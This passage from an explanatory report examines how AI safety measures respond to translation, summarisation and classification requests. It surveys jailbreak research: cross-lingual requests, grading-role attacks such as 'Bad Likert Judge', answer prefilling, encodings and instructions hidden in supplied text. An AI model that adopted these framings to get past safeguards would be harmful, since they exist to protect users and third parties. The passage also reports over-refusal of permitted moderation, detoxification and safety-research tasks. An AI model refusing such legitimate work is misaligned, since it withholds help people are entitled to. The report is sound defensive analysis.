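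This suggests that changing the stated job mostly changes how willing a model is to refuse. The evidence is indirect because the developer's instructions changed while the user's request stayed the same. It is also limited for the newest systems. The 13 models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but each of these handled only 28 to 30 of the requests used for this analysis, compared with 850 for each open-weight model.

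### How far to trust the judges

Fu and colleagues detected refusals with a list of English phrases, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The list included "I cannot" and fragments as short as "As an". A summary containing "As an example" would therefore count as a refusal, and so would a text with restored capitals if the original included "I do not". A translation into Chinese would rarely contain such phrases, and if the model refused in Chinese, the program would count the refusal as a finished job. These errors would make translation look more permissive than it was, so they can't explain why it came last, but they could easily distort the smaller differences in the middle of the table.

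A phrase list also doesn't measure harm, which is why one attack tested by Nguyen and colleagues looked so successful until a stricter judge scored it. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which the choice of judge reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable. An attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge built on ChatGPT.

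More careful judges exist, and Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them against human labels on the same replies. On a set of 400 replies, JADES agreed with the human labels most often, 92.3% of the time. It splits a harmful question into parts and scores how well the reply answers each one. StrongReject, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is, agreed 89.5% of the time, and HarmBench, a purpose-built classifier, agreed 88.3% of the time.

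Mu's second set is harder because it leaves out explicit refusals. People labelled 73 of its 330 replies as successful jailbreaks, so a judge that always answered "failed" would agree with them 77.9% of the time, and raw agreement makes any judge look better than it is. JailbreakBench, which uses a language model to give a single overall verdict, agreed 85.5% of the time. Its other published figures imply that it classified 85 replies as successes, 30 of them wrongly according to the human labels, and missed 18 real successes. By the same arithmetic, JADES classified 77 replies as successes, 10 of them wrongly. JailbreakBench's total of 85 is close to the true 73 only because its two kinds of error partly cancelled out, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel equally for summaries and translations.

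Even the reliability of a single judge is hard to pin down. *JailMeter* (2026), which introduced that second set, reports that StrongReject found only 25.71% of the successful jailbreaks in it. This share is called recall (R). Precision (P) is the share of declared successes that are real, and the F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Mu reports an F1 of 85.0% for StrongReject on the same set. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so this score requires a recall of at least 74%. StrongReject is a set of scoring instructions that a language model must apply, so the disagreement most likely comes from the choice of model. Mu used a recent version of Qwen with its tendency to refuse removed, and a different model may apply the same instructions much more strictly.

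Mu's comparison also covers only English replies, mostly from models several years old. Each judge scores a reply against a harmful question, but a translation task has only a harmful text and an instruction that would be fine with a harmless text. Fu and colleagues had this problem when they scored harmfulness, so they gave their classifier the request that had originally produced each document. A judge designed for transformation tasks would need to compare the reply with the supplied text and identify what the model had added.

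## Is a translation task the same weakness as a prompt in another language?

A user can disguise a harmful request as a translation task, or run the request itself through a translation program and send the model the result. The competitor tries the first method when he asks the bakery's assistant to translate the house recipe into French, and the second when he asks in Swahili for the recipe. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the second method a cross-lingual jailbreak. It involves low-resource languages, which have relatively little training text and the weakest safety training.

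Translation tasks and prompts in another language exploit separate weaknesses. A translation task tests how a model handles a harmful request presented as a job, while a translated request tests how well its safeguards work across languages. A model might refuse harmful requests equally well in eighty languages and still translate anything a user pastes in. Another might handle translation jobs sensibly but answer a direct request in Swahili that it would refuse in English.

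The right response also differs, because completing a translation task is often correct under OpenAI's transformation exception. The exception doesn't cover a request written in another language, since the user has supplied only a question. An unsafe answer to such a request is therefore a clearer failure than most of the completed translations in the last section.

### The 79% figure from 2023

The best-known result on translated requests comes from Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They used Google Translate to put the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench test set into twelve languages, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the replies back into English. Human annotators marked each reply as engaging, refusing, or unclear. GPT-4 engaged with 0.96% of the requests in English and 79.04% in low-resource languages.

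The 79% counts a request as a success if it worked in any of four low-resource languages. Each language alone had a success rate between 15.96% and 53.08%. Four independent attempts at those rates would succeed at least once about 84% of the time, so much of the 79% comes from having four tries. A fairer comparison is with the study's four high-resource languages, which together reached 10.96%. With the same number of tries, safeguards were still much weaker in low-resource languages in 2023.

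In two of the low-resource languages, annotators marked about two-thirds of replies as unclear, meaning neither harmful nor a refusal, often because GPT-4 had named the language or translated the request into English. Nguyen and colleagues later found the same confusion in Vicuna. Mistaking a translated request for a translation task made these models less dangerous, since the user only got their own question back. By Nguyen and colleagues' stricter judge, 24% of the plain English requests to Vicuna succeeded but only 6% of the translated ones did, even though each translated request could succeed in any of four languages.

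More recent tests of simple translation have found lower rates. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small test designed to run on a student's laptop. The model gave no unsafe replies to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe replies to 375 prompts in five other languages (9.3%). The researchers consider the drop from 79% consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. That is plausible, but the two percentages don't measure the size of any improvement, because the researchers tested a different model, used an automatic judge and counted each language separately. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) also reports that simply translating a harmful prompt no longer works well on commercial models, though poor machine translation may explain some of the low rates it found.

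### Counting only prompts that were safe in English

A high rate of unsafe replies in another language doesn't show that translation caused them, because the model may have answered the same prompts unsafely in English. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages and used a measure that removes those prompts:

bypass rate = (prompts safe in English but unsafe in translation) / (prompts safe in English)

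Suppose Model A receives 100 harmful prompts in English and then in one other language, with these results:

| | Unsafe in translation | Safe in translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Unsafe in English | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Model A gives 35 unsafe replies in translation, but eight of those prompts had already failed in English, so its bypass rate is 27 / 90, or 30%. Mean bypass rates in Migone's study ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, which is strong evidence that a safe reply in English does not guarantee a safe reply in another language.

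Chance can produce part of any such rate. A model's replies vary between attempts, so some English prompts that got a safe reply once would get an unsafe one if the researcher sent them again. If each prompt had a 10% chance of an unsafe reply in any language, the bypass rate would be 10% even though language had no effect. Repeating the English prompts and calculating the same rate would show how much to subtract.

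Garbled translations also complicate comparisons between languages. Migone found that bypasses were most common in certain language families, in a broadly similar order across models. But translations into some languages degenerate more than others, and a garbled prompt could either hide the harm from the model or leave it with nothing it can usefully answer. The order therefore can't show which languages have the weakest safeguards. Models also differed in how language family affected them, and this finding is more reliable because it remained after every control Migone applied.

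Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) appears to describe an earlier version of the same evaluation. It used commercial machine translation, with human checks on samples, and an automatic grader scored more than 210,000 replies, which works out to roughly 266 prompts per model in each language. The company presented language family as a strong predictor of unsafe replies, without the later version's warning about garbled translations. Migone is a vice president at the company (Welo Data, 2026), which sells multilingual evaluation and so has a commercial interest in the size of the problem.

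The study also doesn't establish which models are safest. Nine of the ten changed rank when Migone estimated the same quantity from the same replies, using three different ways of conditioning on English safety. A second invented model, Model B, shows how this can happen. It answers only 50 of the 100 prompts safely in English, and 14 of those (28%) become unsafe in translation, so it looks slightly better than Model A at 30%. But suppose Model A also answered those 50 prompts safely in English, and only ten of them became unsafe in translation. Its rate on the shared prompts is then 20%, compared with 28% for Model B. Model A had looked worse because its overall rate also counted 40 harder prompts that it refused in English, some of which it answered unsafely in translation.

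### When English is the less safe language

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, although safeguards are usually expected to be strongest in English. They sent each configuration 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, ten times each, and collected about 1.9 million replies.

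A configuration is a model with particular settings for how randomly it picks words, and the 61 configurations came from only 16 models. The 22 exceptions were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Claude's five. When the researchers used one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16. The pattern is therefore real for some families of models, but 22 of 61 overstates how widespread it is. On a second set of prompts, English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations, including eight of GPT and eight fewer of Grok than before.

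Some of the apparent safety in other languages could come from models failing to understand the prompt. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reported that GPT-4 gave relevant replies in only about 80% of cases in low-resource languages, compared with nearly 100% in high-resource ones. *TukaBench* (2026), a test for African languages, therefore has a separate label, "deflected", for replies that neither refuse nor comply. Zhang and colleagues found incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's replies. After correcting for this, they found that Grok's unsafe rate was still six to nine percentage points higher in English than in each of the low-resource languages.

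To find out where failures come from, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. A student may fail an exam question because she is weak at the subject, because the question is hard, because the exam is in her second language, or because one word in that question was badly translated. A single wrong answer can't distinguish these causes, but the answers of many students to many questions in several languages can. The researchers treat models as the students and safe replies as correct answers:

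P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other terms have these meanings:

- θ is the model's general robustness, and δ adjusts it for that model in a particular language.
- β is the difficulty of the prompt in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty of a language across all prompts.
- τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, beyond what γ already explains.
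- α is how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose a model has θ = 2, a prompt has β = 1, and α = 1. The chance of a safe reply in English is σ(1), about 73%. In a language with γ = 0.5 and δ still zero, it drops to 62%. If the prompt also has τ = 1, perhaps because the translation has lost a warning sign, the chance falls to 38%.

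The calculation must distinguish a hard language from a collection of unusually hard prompts. Zhang and colleagues put all the languages on one scale using 40 anchor prompts whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages. They also assumed that most values of τ are close to zero unless there is strong evidence otherwise. Both choices are reasonable, but they affect the answer. In a simulation where half the prompts became harder in translation, the method chose anchors worse than chance did. It did much better in simulations that resembled the real data.

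Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although six severe mistranslations were among the prompts with the most extreme values. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an institution unfamiliar in the other country. Most of the prompt-specific gap remains unexplained.

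Migone's results and these are compatible, partly because a bypass rate cannot show when English is worse. It leaves out every prompt that got an unsafe reply in English, including those that got a safe one in translation. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 30 of 100 English prompts. When the prompts are translated, 20 of those 30 replies become safe, and 14 of the 70 safe replies become unsafe. The model is safer overall in translation, with 24 unsafe replies instead of 30, but its bypass rate is 14 / 70, or 20%. A developer needs the bypass rate to see what an attacker gains by switching languages after a refusal, and the overall unsafe rate in each language to see which speakers have the least protection.

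Open-weight models also differ in whether they are more vulnerable in English or in other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that translating the prompts in one test set raised the attack success rate against Olmo from 0% to 13.7%, while Llama was most vulnerable in English.

### What this means for translation jobs

Migone and Zhang et al. both tested harmful requests in different languages, so their results don't show how often a model would agree to translate a harmful text. The 44.4% is not a success rate for disguised requests, and Grok's weakness in English doesn't imply that translating into English is riskier than translating out of it. The last section's studies measure behaviour on translation jobs more directly, but Fu et al. tested translation only from English into Chinese. The cross-language results are a good reason not to assume that the refusal rates Fu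 et al. found would hold for other language pairs.

The effect of a disguise may depend on the language. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compares direct harmful requests with requests inside long role-play stories. When the researchers translated the role-play prompts into Bengali, refusals rose by 27.8 percentage points for one model and 41.1 for another. Even the replies that didn't refuse were less harmful outside English. The researchers suspect that the models followed the long stories less competently, though a length limit that cut off more of the non-English replies may explain part of the drop in harmfulness. Changing the language of a disguised request can evidently make the disguise less effective, but this may not happen with translation tasks, which are much simpler than role-play stories.

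The two weaknesses may still have something in common inside the model. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined models' internal activity in 23 languages. In most of the languages, this activity ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the models seldom refused. In those cases, the internal activity distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but this rarely led to a refusal. Similarly, the models tested by Chu and colleagues translated hateful text that they could identify as harmful when told to check first.

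### When a filter cannot read the translation

A translation task can also exploit weak language coverage through its output. Suppose a user pastes in an abusive English text and asks for a Swahili translation. The model and the input filter both process English well, but the output filter has to classify Swahili.

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested how well models classify the same material in several languages. On text translated by people, accuracy at judging toxicity fell by 37 percentage points in Swahili and 20 in Thai, while accuracy at identifying the topic hardly changed. A filter with this weakness might detect that a Swahili leaflet is about a religious minority but not that it is abusive. It could then block both the leaflet and a news report about it, or let both through.

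The number of languages a filter supports is a poor guide to how well it works in each one. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that the makers of two filters report coverage of 17 and 119 languages, but that the training data rely heavily on machine translations of English. Tests that use machine translation may also overstate a filter's accuracy. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, accuracy on safety tasks fell by 15 points in Swahili but only 5 in Tamil, which the researchers attribute to people translating the Swahili toxicity examples and a language model translating the Tamil ones. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) cites a steeper drop for one model, whose F1 score fell from an already poor 36.94 in English to 1.41 in African languages.

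In the Swahili example, the system still has the English source. An exchange filter could judge only the English, which would work if the reply were a faithful translation. But the filter would miss anything the model added, and the transformation exception forbids additions. If the user asks for a translation from Swahili into Thai, the filter may be weak in both languages.

Translating every prompt into English before checking it is a possible remedy, but it introduces errors. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found that models let through to a tool, on average, 39.1% of requests in the original English and between 42.1% and 50.0% of requests translated into English from four other languages. The effect varied by model, and Claude Sonnet 4 let through fewer of the requests translated from Swahili than of the originals. Even a small translation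 error can hide a harmful request. In one mistranslation that Zhang and colleagues found, a phrase about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up.

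## When does a classification task produce the content it is meant to label?

Classification is one of the safer transformation tasks when the model only chooses a label, because a label reveals far less of a text than a translation does. The risk rises when the user also asks for new examples of what a label covers, because an example written to illustrate hate speech is itself hate speech.

### How much a label can reveal

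A label chosen from k categories carries at most log₂(k) bits of information. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, and a score on a five-point scale carries at most about 2.3 bits.

Suppose the house cake has eight ingredients, each with 16 plausible amounts. Specifying all eight amounts takes 8 × log₂(16) = 32 bits, far more than one score can convey. The competitor could submit guesses and ask for a score on each, but he would need at least 14 scores, even with very well-chosen guesses.

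This limit covers only the label, and moderation tools often return more than that. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that takes a written policy and a text to classify, and gives reasoning for its decision. Even the 200-character justification in the first section's protocol has room for a short list of ingredients. A justification can disclose new information only if it draws on knowledge beyond the supplied text. A company that needs only the label can have its software discard the rest of the reply, which limits disclosure to log₂(k) bits per request, however the user words it.

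A model that returns only a label is more likely to get the label wrong than to produce prohibited content. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models as annotators and found that Mistral labelled 60.4% of non-hateful tweets as hate speech and Qwen 53.3%. The third, Zephyr, tended to miss harmful posts. Such errors could lead a platform to remove innocent posts or leave abusive ones online, but they don't give anyone instructions for causing harm.

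### From judging to writing

Suppose the bakery's clerk wants to check the assistant's labels. She has plenty of public recipe cards but no secret ones, so she asks the assistant to write a few cards that deserve the label "secret". She is still working on classification, but the assistant now has to write a text instead of judging one. Its best example is the house recipe in its own instructions. The assistant would write the same cards for the competitor if he sent the same message.

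OpenAI's transformation exception allows the assistant to label content but doesn't cover writing the example to be labeled. If the user hasn't supplied any prohibited information, any that appears in the reply must come from the assistant.

The assistant could instead make up a cake recipe, which might work well enough for the clerk's test but would be useless to the competitor. This could also work for some dangerous instructions, since a classifier can probably learn from instructions that look real but wouldn't work. It doesn't work for hate speech, because a made-up insult to a religious group still insults that group.

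Models seem to treat labelling and writing differently. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same three commercial models for both tasks. GPT-4o-mini refused 96.2% of 3,400 direct requests for hateful text, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku refused all of them. Yet the researchers also used all three models, along with three other judges, to give yes-or-no labels to 791,283 texts. In a separate labelling test, only 0.025% of Gemini's answers were unusable.

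However, the refusals depended heavily on wording. A different framing reduced the refusal rate to 29.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 79.9% for Gemini and 87.7% for Claude. Much of the resulting text was harmless, partly because half the requests in the full dataset asked for favourable views of a group, so the drop in refusals is a poor measure of how much hate speech the new framing produced. The study's figures also conflict on how much of GPT-4o-mini's output was hateful, with one table giving 3.6% and another implying about 15%.

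Chu and colleagues also found that OpenAI's moderation service flagged replies far less often when models wrote mainly from their own knowledge than when they translated supplied text. On average, it flagged 9.5% and 7.1% of replies in the two writing tasks, though Gemini 3 Pro's rate in one of them was 41.4%.

### Unit 42's numbers

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Bad Likert Judge* in December 2024. The paper reports that a model asked to grade harmful text can often be led to write such text. The title refers to the Likert scale, a rating scale common in surveys.

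The team used 1,440 cases and six unnamed models. It also sent each model the same requests directly, so the study has the baseline that many jailbreak studies lack. But the summary gives the average increase in attack success rate as "more than 60%", while the body gives it as over 75 percentage points.

The published results for each model make it possible to check. These averages leave out attempts to extract a model's own instructions, which had very different results:

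| Model | Success rate, direct request | Success rate, grading role |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0% | 78% |
| Model 2 | 1% | 82% |
| Model 3 | 4% | 83% |
| Model 4 | 3% | 85% |
| Model 5 | 6% | 37% |
| Model 6 | 59% | 88% |
| Average | 12% | 75% |

The average increase is about 63 percentage points, which fits the summary. The figure in the body matches the final success rate, so Unit 42 may have reported that rate as the increase. The models differed widely. Model 6 had the highest success rate in the grading role, but it already produced harmful text for most direct requests.

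Unit 42 then repeated the test with content filters on both prompts and replies, at their strongest setting. It reports an average reduction of 89.2 percentage points. This is impossible, because no model had a success rate that high to begin with. The number makes sense only as a relative reduction:

75% × (1 − 0.892) ≈ 8%

On that reading, the filters stopped most of the attacks, but about one attempt in twelve still succeeded. Unit 42 acknowledges that filters can block legitimate requests but doesn't say how often. A later section covers this problem.

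The table omits the category closest to the bakery's problem, which is extracting a model's instructions. Unit 42 reports a 100% success rate for Model 1 and 0% for the other five models, whose replies were usually too generic to be harmful. A model that can be tricked into writing hateful text or malware is therefore not necessarily as easy to trick into revealing a developer's secrets.

Another language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded. It was 85% accurate on Unit 42's own test set, so differences of a few points between models mean little. The study is also about two years old, and because it does not name the models, outsiders cannot check whether the developers have fixed the problem.

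### Does grading require the ability to write?

Unit 42 argues that a model can grade harmful text only if it has learned what makes text harmful. This is very plausible, but recognising harmful text is easier than writing it, so a model that can grade it may not be able to produce it.

A program can also label a kind of content without being able to write it. One of the classifiers that Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained, for example, has 184 million parameters and can output only "hateful" or "not hateful". A general-purpose model can do both, so its developer has to rely on refusal training and filters to allow the labeling and prevent the writing. For a team that only needs labels, a classifier that cannot write is the safer choice, and it may also be cheaper to run.

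### Why moderation teams need specimens

Refusing every request for examples of harmful text would make moderation classifiers harder to build, because real examples of some kinds of harm are hard to obtain. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes using synthetic data for categories that are scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to write. *GRAID* (Kazemi Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025) found that adding model-written examples to a small set of harmful texts significantly improved classifiers.

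Training on generated examples can improve a classifier substantially. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 67,452 of their generated texts, half of them hateful, and its average F1 score on four outside tests rose from 70.7% to 78.4%. For hate about newer topics, such as the war in Ukraine, 540 generated examples raised the same model's score from 61.0% to 76.7%. A team that had to wait for enough real posts would be slower to respond to a new kind of abuse.

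Specimens also help find what a classifier misses. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), OpenAI's moderation tool was 99.06% accurate on one older dataset but only 37.17% accurate on newly generated harmful comments. Human annotators, deciding by majority vote, distinguished harmful from harmless comments 96% of the time. Some of the tool's misses may be comments that people find harmful but OpenAI's categories don't cover. Even so, a company that tested the tool only on the older dataset would be far too confident in it.

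Developers can make some examples of hateful text from templates instead of having a model write them. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* describes sentence templates that insult whatever fills a blank. The sentence is hateful if the blank is filled with an ethnic group, but harmless if it is filled with a black blanket. Adding 69,000 curated examples of this kind raised an earlier model's score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Templates cannot reproduce the variety of real abuse, but they let developers control exactly what the text contains.

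Classifiers also need harmless examples. The training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) include texts that share a topic and vocabulary with harmful ones but contain no usable instructions. A general-purpose model could write such texts without producing disallowed content, and they could help a classifier avoid the mistakes of the bakery's word filter.

### How models handle legitimate requests

Models do comply with some requests for examples of sensitive content. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to generate examples of several kinds of sensitive content for an annotation project, but took its hate speech examples from existing datasets.

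Other teams use models that no longer refuse. *X-Guard* (2025), which presents a multilingual moderation system, generated harmful replies with a version of Llama modified not to refuse. Chu and colleagues built their test material by collecting 2,500 answers from an uncensored model and keeping the 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation service flagged. Attackers can use the same models, which weakens the case for refusing to write a hateful sentence. The case for refusing to write technical instructions is stronger, because a small uncensored model may not know enough to write ones that work.

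Refusals can also distort the data of teams that use ordinary models. Building *SynthDetoxM* (2025), a dataset of toxic sentences and polite rewrites, required training a separate classifier to remove refusals. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) notes that synthetic abuse often reflects the safety limits of the model that wrote it, including a tendency to avoid some categories of harm. A classifier trained on such data could be weakest on the material that models refuse most.

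Models can refuse even tasks that make a text less harmful. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested whether nine models would remove the abuse from offensive posts while keeping the meaning. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the dataset. These rates include replies that did the task but added moral advice. The refused posts were generally more toxic than average. Posts about nationality were 1.63 times as common among the refusals as in the datasets, so people attacked for their nationality may get less help from a tool that rewrites abusive posts.

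Safety researchers have had similar trouble. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format text describing the institute's test scenarios. The institute presents this as an anecdote. In its formal tests, however, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 also refused safety-related research tasks far more often than GPT-5 or the older Opus 4.1 did.

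Explaining the purpose of a request may not prevent a refusal. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in an authorised competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the students' authorisation or role, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the statements caused most of the difference, rather than the students who made them asking for more sensitive things. A moderation team that explains why it needs specimens could also be refused, since an attacker can give the same explanation.

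A prompt that reliably produces examples for researchers may do the same for anyone who obtains it. In 2026, a researcher reported that a prompt written to generate data for safety research was easy to misuse across many companies' models, and decided not to publish the prompt.

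## Why do safeguards respond to the framing of a request?

Students who said they were defending a network with permission got more refusals than students who didn't, and Llama 2 was more likely to work on a harmful document when asked to summarize it than when asked to translate it. In both cases the framing changed more than the substance. Researchers have offered several explanations for this sensitivity. More than one could apply to the same model, but each can be tested against the evidence.

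### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models. One, which the paper calls competing objectives, is that developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these goals conflict.

Wei and colleagues point to the formula that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4. In simplified form, training maximises

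R − β·KL + γ·L

R is higher for replies that people prefer, KL measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier version of itself, and L measures how well it still predicts ordinary text. The weights β and γ are positive. Refusing a harmful request can raise R, but the other two terms reward the model for continuing text much as it did before.

If a competitor asks a bakery's AI assistant to translate the secret house recipe into French, the assistant's training to follow instructions pushes it to comply, while its training to keep the recipe secret pushes it to refuse. Calling the task a translation probably makes the assistant more likely to comply, because developers reward models for completing translations far more often than for declining them.

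Wei and colleagues tested the idea on 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. Two attacks that made the usual wording of a refusal less likely succeeded on seven (22%) and eight (25%) of the requests to GPT-4. Close variants without this feature succeeded on two (6%) and none. These numbers are small, and only one of the two attacks worked at all on Claude v1.3. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) studied 32 models and found that writing the start of a model's answer for it multiplied the attack success rate by 3.4 on average.

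All of these attacks interfere with how the answer is worded, which a translation request doesn't do. Chu and colleagues tested translation more directly by asking six models to check a hateful text before translating it. Each model's verdict matched its action more than 93.5% of the time, so the models rarely judged a text harmful and then translated it anyway. If they had recognised the harm and simply put helpfulness first, they should often have done this. For most of the models, being told to translate without checking produced much the same behaviour as an ordinary translation request, although GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful replies rose by 23.4 percentage points.

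This looks more like a missing check for harm than a conflict between safety and obedience that safety loses. But the experiment can't rule out competing objectives, because once the user asks the model to check for harm, obedience and safety favour the same reply.

### Mismatched generalisation

The other weakness that Wei and colleagues describe is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more material than safety training does, so a model can have abilities in areas where it has not learned to refuse. They illustrate this with harmful requests written in a standard text encoding. GPT-4, the more capable of the two models, was less safe on this test because it could read the encoding. The requests succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually couldn't make sense of them.

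Fu and colleagues propose a version of this idea, the task-coverage hypothesis, that applies directly to transformation tasks. Developers make models useful by training them on many ordinary language tasks, including summarising and translating, but Fu and colleagues suggest that safety training concentrates on questions that arrive without accompanying text. A model could therefore learn to refuse "How do I commit tax fraud?" without learning what to do when someone pastes in a guide to tax fraud and asks for a three-sentence summary.

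Chu and colleagues looked for the gap in the largest public collection of human preferences used for safety training. They read 500 entries and found none that resembled a translation task. If the 500 were a random sample, such tasks probably make up less than about 0.6% of the collection, because a larger share would have produced at least one example 95% of the time. This is good evidence about this dataset, but the developers of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro may have used very different data.

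The best support for the task-coverage hypothesis comes from experiments that change the training. When Kim and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model to refuse direct requests, the training barely helped with dangerous drafts. Training on drafts helped much more, as the hypothesis predicts.

Fu and colleagues' measurements fit less well with the idea that safety training covers questions and neglects ordinary language tasks. If that were so, models should refuse translation about as rarely as summarising, but Llama 2 refused translation more than any other task, including answering questions about the document. One possible reason is that the translation was into Chinese, which Llama 2 handled less well than English, but the researchers tested no other language.

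Fu and colleagues also found that Llama 2 refused to summarise short documents more often than long ones, and suggested that its safety training had contained mostly short texts. Chu and colleagues lengthened harmful texts by repeating them, which made little difference to translation for most of the models they tested. But when the texts neared the maximum length the models could read, harmful replies rose by up to 7.8 percentage points for Llama 2 and 21.1 for Llama 3. Gaps in safety training coverage may therefore differ between model families, so a developer would have to look for them in each one.

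### Does the model miss the harm or fail to act on it?

"Failing to generalise" could mean that a model doesn't recognise harm in an unfamiliar kind of request, or that it recognises the harm and doesn't refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* offers a way to tell these apart. The researchers averaged a model's internal activity over harmful prompts (μ_H) and over harmless ones (μ_N), then took the direction from one average to the other:

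d = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

A new prompt's position along d is its harm score, and a classifier can flag prompts that score above a threshold. A direction learned from well-resourced languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages, but the threshold had to be different.

Suppose harmful prompts in English score about 8 and harmless ones about 2, so the threshold is 5. In another language the scores might be 4 and 1. The harmful prompts still score higher, but none of them reaches 5. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 for that language would solve the problem without teaching the model anything new about harm.

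Changing the task might shift harm scores in the same way as changing the language. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results are consistent with this, since their system prompts affected how readily models refused much more than how well they distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones. But nobody appears to have measured the harm score of a single document while changing only the task.

Safe behaviour may also be harder to extend to new tasks than unsafe behaviour. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares systems that learned by imitating a safe teacher with systems that imitated an unsafe one, in drone navigation and in customer-management work by language models. The learners copied both kinds of teacher about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. Although both kinds of work are very different from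 translation, the result suggests that a model which refuses properly in training may not do so elsewhere.

### Instructions and data

A translation request contains an instruction and a text to translate. Most software keeps the two separate. For example, a translation program with a language menu and a text box never treats text in the box as a menu choice. But a language model receives both parts as one sequence of tokens and has to infer which part is the instruction.

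A model can mistake data for instructions or instructions for data. It makes the first mistake when it obeys a line hidden in a plum cake recipe. Vicuna made the second when it translated harmful requests written in other languages instead of responding to them.

*ASIDE* (2025) measures the separation with 9,160 pairs of instructions and texts. The researchers insert an unrelated command, such as a request to name a colour, either beside the real instruction or inside the text. A model scores well if it carries out the command when it is beside the instruction and ignores it when it is inside the text. *ASIDE* proposes building the separation into the model's architecture, so that the model doesn't have to infer it from wording.

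Models may also apply less scrutiny to supplied text than to their own knowledge. Chu and colleagues gave six models a hateful text and asked them to write posts about a fictional character. One version of the instruction told them to use only that text, and the other let them add their own knowledge. Restricting them to the supplied text raised the rate of harmful replies by 8.5 percentage points for Gemma, 12.8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 23.4 for Vicuna and 31.9 for GPT-4 Turbo. The two Llama models produced no harmful replies under either instruction.

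Chu and colleagues conclude that a model's own knowledge passes through stricter internal filtering. The hate in the post may instead be diluted, because a model that is allowed to add its own material has more harmless things to say. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI's transformation exception also requires some leniency towards supplied text, at least for translation and summarising.

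Better separation of instructions from data would protect the bakery from the hidden line in the plum cake recipe. It would do much less to stop the competitor, because his request to translate the house recipe is a real instruction from a user and comes with no data that the model could confuse it with. Separation also wouldn't stop a model from faithfully translating a harmful text, because a good translator treats the text purely as material.

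### How wording becomes a cue

Another explanation is that safeguards respond to triggering cues more than to purpose or effect. These cues can enter training through human labels. The annotation guide for *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, describes phrases such as "step-by-step" and "secretly" as possible signs of an unsafe prompt. This is sensible advice for annotators, who also read the rest of the sentence, but a model trained on their labels may learn to rely on the phrase alone.

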